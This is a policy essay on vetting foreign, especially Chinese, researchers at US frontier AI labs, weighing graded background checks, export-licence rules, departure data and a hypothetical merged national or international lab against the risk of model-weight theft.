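Just Security proposes that labs adopt a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Companies in other industries already use such plans. The Commerce Department expects them to cover physical and computer security, training, screening of staff and regular self-assessment. For an AI lab, Just Security would add a record of what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. The depth of each person's vetting would depend on the harm that he or she could do:

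| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, without sensitive access | Citizenship or immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Question unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge | A review of travel, personal contacts, and business or financial ties involving certain countries |
| Move raw model weights, or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, standards adapted from those for security clearances, and continuous checks |

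An employee who designs the company's website would need only the first check, while an engineer who can copy a whole model would face something close to a clearance investigation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also matched the depth of vetting to a person's access. Graded vetting would spare most staff an intrusive inquiry and let investigators focus on the few people who could do the most damage.

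The middle level could still catch many innocent people. Just Security takes the test for this level from arms export rules, under which a company looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there and continuing contact with their citizens. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and calls them every week has both. A sensible reviewer would treat family visits as normal and look for something more, such as undisclosed payments, but the plan does not guarantee this, and an anxious company may refuse access whenever it is in doubt.

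### Where nationality still decides

Graded vetting cannot give all foreign employees equal access to controlled technology, because the export rules treat countries differently. A British and a Chinese engineer might apply for the same post and both pass every check. If the work involves controlled technology, an existing exemption may allow the company to show it to the British engineer without a licence. No comparable exemption covers Chinese citizens, so the company would have to apply for a licence for the Chinese engineer, submit the engineer's résumé so that officials could judge the risk, and keep the engineer away from the controlled work until the officials replied.

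The rules on weapons technology are stricter, because the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security accepts that labs would probably have to exclude these employees from some tests, such as those that try to get weapons information out of a model. It argues that these employees could keep using models for other work, and that a person's conduct and contacts should decide every case the law leaves open.

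This restriction is much narrower than the one in June, but it could still harm a career. Safety testing is important work at a frontier lab, and someone who cannot take part in the most sensitive tests may find it harder to lead a team that runs them. Even without suspecting a Chinese candidate of anything, managers may avoid hiring them if a licence could take months and an equally good candidate does not need one.

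### What staff say they fear

Asian and Asian American employees say they increasingly worry that others will suspect them because of their origins. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. That suspicion remains unproven. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* reports that some people in the industry feared Asian Americans with no connection to the case would take the blame.

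In the Los Angeles Times article *How China created a spy network in California. ‘They will try anything’*, Victor Shih, who directs a centre on China at the University of California, San Diego, said that many Chinese people at Californian companies feel targeted, and that some believe they have missed promotions because of suspicion. Shih thought security had been "way too lax before", but warned that "now we're running the risk of a witch hunt". He suggested that companies protect their secrets with rules that ignore race and nationality.

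Shih also believed that suspicion was already driving some innocent scientists to China. He gave no figures, and complaints about promotion are weak evidence that people are leaving the country. An employee who feels passed over may instead move to another American company, or stay and say less. The complaints still matter because some concern harm already done to people who stayed.

Other employees have been more worried about weak security. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns with the company's leaders since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Some of the pressure for tighter controls at the labs thus comes from researchers,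 whereas the scientists who organised at Los Alamos in 1954 were protesting against a security decision.

### Who has actually left?

The best record of departures shows that most Chinese AI researchers stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from China who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates stayed long term, so this group left at close to the usual rate. Sheehan called America's success in keeping them "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

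Chinese researchers also had reasons to be anxious during these years. Some who stayed told Sheehan and Zhuang that they felt under suspicion, and several described customs officers seizing and searching their electronic devices or those of people they knew. Their experience suggests that fear alone does not reliably predict who will leave.

The study is less informative about frontier labs in particular. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors, six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts, and 41 worked for companies. More than half of those 41 were at seven large firms, including Google and Meta, which leaves at most 20 at all other American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The study also recorded where people went but did not establish why. One of the ten who returned to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023, but Sheehan and Zhuang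 do not attribute his move to suspicion or vetting.

Carnegie China's larger study also found few departures. For every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China, according to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. The bigger change was among people who never came. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Carnegie China thought better opportunities at home and barriers to entering the United States had probably both contributed. Chinese doctoral students showed a similar pattern after 2016.

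Neither study can measure the effect of the June letter, because both use data from 2025 or earlier. Even the effects of the recent visa restrictions may not appear in the data yet, since many of the researchers chose where to study or work several years ago. A foreign employee who decided in June 2026 to leave might wait for a bonus, a new visa or the end of a school year.

The resignations that drew attention to security in 2026 were not protests against vetting. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the labs were developing AI too dangerously, and he wanted stricter checks on staff. Will DePue, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders put speed ahead of security. Researchers who objected to the treatment of foreigners might have left more quietly, especially if they needed a new employer to sponsor their visas. The labs' records of resignations and refused job offers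 since June 12 might show whether this happened.

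## Would heavy vetting in one consolidated AI lab push researchers away?

A researcher who dislikes the security rules at one AI company can apply to another. If the government merged the companies into a single supervised lab, that choice would mostly disappear, and anyone who failed the lab's vetting might have to go abroad to keep doing the same work. The number who left would depend mainly on how many people the rules excluded. A lab open only to American citizens could lose much of its staff at once, and some of them would probably join a rival. Losses would be far smaller if the lab kept its strictest checks for a few sensitive posts, unless those checks scared other staff into leaving.

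### Who wants to merge the labs

People who favour or expect a government AI lab have different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the OpenAI memo about China, was concerned with national security. He predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the AI companies would in effect become part of a government-led security project, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a technology news summary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. SoylentNews reports that he thought nationalisation unlikely but wanted the government and the companies to work closely together.

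Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, focus more on the public benefit. They doubt that the two companies will ever make a lasting profit. If the companies fail in the stock market, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over, run the research like a national laboratory and manage the data centres like public utilities. They do not discuss vetting, but their version might need less of it because they want the most important models to be open, and a lab that published its model weights would not have to protect them from theft. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A government that agreed with him would presumably guard its models as closely as its bomb designs.

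The security argument for a merger is that one lab is easier to protect than several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which covers arguments for and against, gives possible reasons. A single lab would have fewer computer systems for a thief to attack, more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. A merger would also reduce competition between Western companies, which may tempt them to neglect safety.

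But a merger would also give some employees access to more secrets. A spy at Anthropic today cannot read OpenAI's files, but might learn the best methods of both companies if they merged. The merged lab would therefore have good reason to vet its staff more strictly than the companies do now. Forethought expects that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would put more effort into stealing them and perhaps start sooner. It is unsure which effect would be greater. A very large project might even be harder to defend, because it would have more people and buildings.

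Forethought's best guess is that merging AI labs into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it considers this very uncertain. One of its concerns is that fewer independent experts would be able to recognise and expose misconduct. Heavy vetting could make this worse. An employee who objected to how the government used a model might lose access on security grounds, as physicists feared they might after the Oppenheimer hearing, and no other American lab could offer similar work.

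Other critics doubt the government could run such a lab well. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state has much more control over the economy, TBPN Digest reports. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies will use shareholdings, subsidies and national-security vetoes, and are unlikely to seize AI companies. Governments could then require strict vetting as a condition of funding or contracts without merging the labs, and researchers would still have several employers to choose from.

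### How the national laboratories admit foreigners

The nearest existing model for a merged lab is the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to energy and computing. About 40,000 foreign scientists had access to them in fiscal year 2023, according to figures from Senator Tom Cotton's office reported in NTD's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Ban Chinese Researchers From National Labs*. Foreign scientists need approval to visit or work at a laboratory. This approval covers unclassified research, while secret work normally requires a security clearance and American citizenship.

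Cotton and Senator Mike Lee cited the Department's figures for Chinese nationals in a letter of June 23, 2026, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) published. *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, gives these totals for fiscal year 2025:

| Type of access | Chinese nationals |
|---|---|
| Short visits | About 1,900 |
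| Long research assignments | About 1,300 |
| Formal jobs | About 2,100 |
| Use of research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 times |

The rows do not add up to a number of people, because the last row counts occasions and one person may appear in several rows. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work at the laboratories in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents. The Washington Free Beacon cites 28,028 Chinese visitors between September 2021 and August 2024, but it describes the combined total for China, Russia and Iran as "trips", so a scientist who visited several times may be counted each time.

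The US Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories, unless they are permanent residents. Cotton and Lee, who chair the Senate's intelligence and energy committees, introduced the bill with three other senators. The Energy Secretary could also admit someone whose presence had benefits that "outweigh the national security and economic risks". This would restore some of the freedom General Groves had in wartime to weigh a scientist's usefulness against the danger.

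In January 2026 eleven senators, including Cotton and Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese nationals, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). They argued that vetting individuals was not enough, because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing threatens people living abroad. They also thought the Energy Department could not properly check so many applicants, especially when some hide their ties to the Communist Party.

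The senators are right that a background check cannot show whether someone will give in to a threat next year, but this argument does not fully support their bill. The bill would let in a Chinese citizen with American permanent residence, who is still subject to Chinese law and may have parents in China. A naturalised American can have parents there too. The exemption makes sense if years of living in America are evidence that someone is trustworthy, but then the government is judging people by more than their citizenship, as ordinary vetting does.

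A merged AI lab would probably face the same demand from Congress. Even if its founders planned to vet only the most sensitive posts, a later Congress could exclude whole nationalities. Researchers would have to consider that risk when deciding whether to join.

The lab would also find it harder than the national laboratories do to separate secret work from open work. A chemist at a national laboratory can use an unclassified instrument without entering the building where others design weapons. AI researchers often use the newest model for everyday tasks, so losing access to it could stop most of their work. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two models, as *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes.

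### What has changed since the 1950s

After losing their clearances, Qian could still teach at Caltech for five years, and Oppenheimer kept running his institute at Princeton. If a merged AI lab excluded a researcher, they could also teach, or work on smaller models at an ordinary software company, but they could not train frontier models in the United States. Fewer people would resign, because some would accept vetting they disliked if they had no comparable job to go to. But those who did leave and wanted to continue the same work would be more likely to go abroad.

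Researchers today also have much better job options abroad than Qian did. China had no missile programme for him to join when he lost his clearance in 1950, whereas Chinese companies now train frontier AI models. Sheehan and Zhuang note that researchers had few opportunities to do leading AI work in China five or ten years ago, but can now do it there without working in a second language. This makes a researcher rejected by an American lab more likely to join a rival.

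The lab would lose even more researchers because many of its staff would be foreign. In the 1950s, most of the well-known scientists who lost clearances were American citizens, who would have had to leave their own country to join a rival state. Many leading AI researchers in America took their first degrees abroad, so a rule based on citizenship could remove a large part of the staff without any evidence against them. An Indian or Canadian engineer would be more likely to go home or to another American ally than to China, so the United States would lose more researchers than China gained.

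Pay can keep people in their jobs while it lasts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to recruit AI experts, and that one company founder claimed to have been offered $1.25 billion over four years. Ordinary researchers earn much less, but many AI employees own shares or have been promised them if they stay. If a merged lab honoured those promises, many would probably put up with an intrusive background check.

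Schneier and Sanders would instead bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees go elsewhere. Many might leave over pay alone, so a manager who looked only at the number of resignations could wrongly blame the vetting. Researchers who are already rich could also afford to resign over a security rule, which few government scientists could do in the 1950s.

AI researchers' need for large computers tends to keep them in America. David Bohm could continue his theoretical work in Brazil with little equipment, but a frontier AI researcher needs thousands of specialised chips. Sheehan and Zhuang say the United States has a major advantage over China in access to the best ones. This limits what a researcher can achieve in China and makes it less attractive, and the same is true of most smaller countries. However, a lab with few chips has a strong reason to hire someone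 who knows which experiments are likely to fail, because it cannot run them all.

The information a departing AI researcher carries also goes out of date much faster than Qian's did. The American government held Qian for five years partly so that his knowledge would age. Schneier and Sanders think a frontier AI model loses most of its commercial value within months, when a newer one appears. Details of a model probably age almost as quickly, so a year away from secret work could leave a researcher with much less to tell a rival.

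General skill stays useful longer than knowledge of current secrets. Qian was useful to China in 1955 largely because he knew how to organise a research programme, and someone who has run a large AI project could be useful in the same way. Making researchers wait before joining a rival would therefore protect current secrets much better than it would prevent the rival from building a better lab.

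### China's own limits on travel

In the 1950s, the United States prevented some Chinese scientists from leaving while Beijing tried to get them back. In 2026, China began requiring some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that May. Officials choose people by how important they are to the country, not only by their rank or employer. China had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists and senior staff at state companies.

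By September, officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

China has published a separate set of rules, which took effect on September 15. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that citizens who break the rules on importing or exporting technology can lose the right to leave the country. Someone who has engaged in illegal activity abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after returning. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials could define the offences vaguely and change them easily.

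These limits should make some Chinese researchers in America less willing to go home. A person who accepts a senior job in Beijing may later need permission to travel abroad for a conference or to visit a child at university. The limits may also encourage young engineers in China to leave before they become important enough for officials to notice. America could gain from both effects, but only if it admitted these people and let them work, and a lab open only to citizens would not hire them.

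The limits also strengthen the senators' case for caution. A Chinese researcher at an American lab who visits his parents in China could fear that officials will stop him from leaving again, and the officials could use that fear to demand information. A lab would handle this risk better by keeping in regular contact with staff than by checking them once at hiring, provided employees could report a threat without losing their jobs.

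### How many leading researchers have stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers stayed at American institutions, while ten moved to Chinese ones. The sample is small, so even if it were random, the true share moving to Chinese institutions could be between about 5% and 18%.

The 100 came from a sample of 675 authors, which the original researchers drew from 175 randomly chosen papers accepted at one conference. They classified companies by the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing might count as being at an American institution. The study may therefore slightly overstate how many people were physically in the United States.

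The researchers who went to China tended to be influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large AI-focused technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot, has raised more than $1 billion, and American start-ups build products on its models. Even if a merged lab lost only a few researchers, a rival could gain someone as important as Yang.

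This record is encouraging for a lab with moderate vetting, because most of the researchers stayed through years of visa problems and public suspicion. It is a much weaker guide to the effects of a citizens-only rule. The people in the study could change jobs within America, and nearly half of those who stayed worked for companies. After a merger, a non-citizen would have far fewer places to work in the country.

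### A worked example

Suppose a merged lab has 2,000 researchers, half of them foreign nationals. These numbers and the rates that follow are assumptions chosen for easy calculation, and the real figures could be quite different.

If the lab adopts a citizens-only rule, all 1,000 foreign researchers lose their jobs. If 10% of them join a rival state's labs, the rival gains 100 people.

Now suppose the lab applies full vetting only to the 200 most sensitive posts and excludes the 100 foreign nationals in them. It offers them other work, but 20% quit, and 10% of those who quit, or two people, join a rival. If fear also drives out 2% of the other 900 foreign employees, another 18 people leave, and about two of them join the rival. In total, the lab loses 38 people, about four of them to the rival.

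Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Rule and assumption | Leave the lab | Join a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 1,000 | 100 |
| Full vetting for 200 posts | 38 | About 4 |
| The same, but all 100 excluded people quit | 118 | About 12 |
| The same, but fear drives out 20% of the other 900 | 200 | 20 |
| The same, but 30% of those who leave join a rival | 38 | About 11 |

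The number of people the citizens-only rule forces out matters most. Even if fear were ten times as strong as first assumed, limited vetting would send the rival only a fifth as many researchers as that rule would. The share who join a rival also matters, but it affects both policies equally. If 30% joined, the citizens-only rule would send the rival 300 people.

Under limited vetting, fear among the 900 employees who aren't excluded is the main thing to watch. The lab loses nine people for each additional percentage point of them who quit out of fear, but only one for each additional point of the 100 excluded employees who quit. Managers might therefore keep more people by explaining the rules clearly to the 900 than by offering better jobs to the 100.

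The 10% assumption could be wrong in either direction. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten of the 13 people who left American institutions went to Chinese ones, but all 13 were of Chinese origin. The foreign half of a merged lab would include many people with no connection to China. If 400 of the 1,000 were Chinese and nobody else would work for China, one in four of the Chinese researchers would have to go there to make up the 100. That seems high for people leaving by choice, but less so for people who have just lost their jobs because of their nationality.

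The example also assumes that vetting excludes every foreign national in a sensitive post. A lab that judged people individually would clear some of them and lose fewer people. But the calculation leaves out American citizens of Chinese descent, some of whom might leave because they expected to be treated as suspects next. It also leaves out people who never apply, and studies of Chinese students suggest that they could come to outnumber those who resign.

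A citizens-only rule would do most of its damage inside the lab, whatever the rival gained. The lab would lose half its researchers, a much larger share than German universities lost in 1933 and 1934, so the damage could be greater than the German figures suggest. The remaining staff would also have to find and train replacements while the rival kept working.

### If the rival is a member

An international lab would change the purpose of vetting. In a national lab, security officers worry most about the rival's citizens. If the rival government helped found the lab, it would expect to send its researchers, and excluding them could end the agreement. The United States, Russia and China already belong to ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, though ITER has much less military importance than frontier AI.

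Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers AGI development by a group of governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Who could work on such a project would depend largely on which countries joined. If only the United States and its allies were members, a British or Canadian researcher could work there without becoming American, but a Chinese researcher might face the same ban as in a national lab.

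If China joined, the lab could not rely only on each government to vouch for its own citizens, because a government might itself send spies. The lab would have to depend more on rules that applied equally to everyone. For example, it might let staff use the models only on supervised computers and require two people from different countries to approve any copying of the weights. These controls would also be useful in a national lab, but an international one could hardly operate without them.

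If China were a member of an international lab, a researcher who moved back there would not necessarily be a loss to the other members, since China would already have a right to some of the results. The greater danger would be that a member withdrew, took its researchers home and used what they had learned to build a competing system. Vetting individuals would do little to prevent that. The members would need an agreement about what each could take when it left, and some way to check that no member was running a secret project at home.

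### Are a few departures cheaper than a stolen model?

Supporters of strict vetting can reply that even 100 departures would do less harm than the theft of a powerful model. A researcher needs time, colleagues and computers to be useful to a rival, while a thief can run stolen weights as soon as they have enough suitable chips. The thief can also copy the weights. This argument justifies careful checks on the people who can access the weights.

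A vetting rule is justified only if it reduces the chance of theft enough to outweigh the loss of researchers. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one theft would do as much harm as 1,000 researchers joining a rival. Limited vetting, which sends the rival about four people, would do more good than harm if it lowered the chance of theft by more than 0.4 percentage points. The citizens-only rule sends 96 more people, so it would have to lower the chance by a further 9.6 points. Counting the other researchers the lab would lose would raise that requirement.

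Someone who thought a theft would be ten times as harmful would need a further reduction of only about one point. Even that is doubtful if the lab's access controls work, because the other 900 foreign employees cannot reach the weights and dismissing them would do little to prevent this kind of theft. If the controls are weak, dismissing these employees might help more, but so would fixing the controls, which would also stop disloyal citizens and some hackers.

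The Manhattan Project's history gives some support to each side. A citizens-only rule would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were Americans. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

A better argument for excluding more people is that a rival can learn a great deal without stealing a model. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, warned in Mint's *AI national security threat* that employees could reveal what a company was working on and who its partners were. A researcher with no access to the weights might still know which training methods work, and that knowledge could save a rival months of experiments.

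But dismissed researchers would take the same knowledge with them. If 100 of them joined a rival, they could legally use their general skills there, and the lab would find it hard to tell whether they were also passing on secrets. If the lab instead kept them and gave them access only to the projects they needed, there would still be some risk of leaks, but most of them would have less reason to leave.

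Theft is a weaker reason for heavy vetting when the stolen model will soon be out of date. A rival that steals a model mainly to compete with American companies may have only a few months before a better one appears, while a researcher who leaves for that rival can improve its models for years. But a stolen model that can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid remains dangerous after newer models appear. The case for heavy vetting, even if it drives some researchers away, is therefore strongest for the small number of people who can copy models with these abilities.
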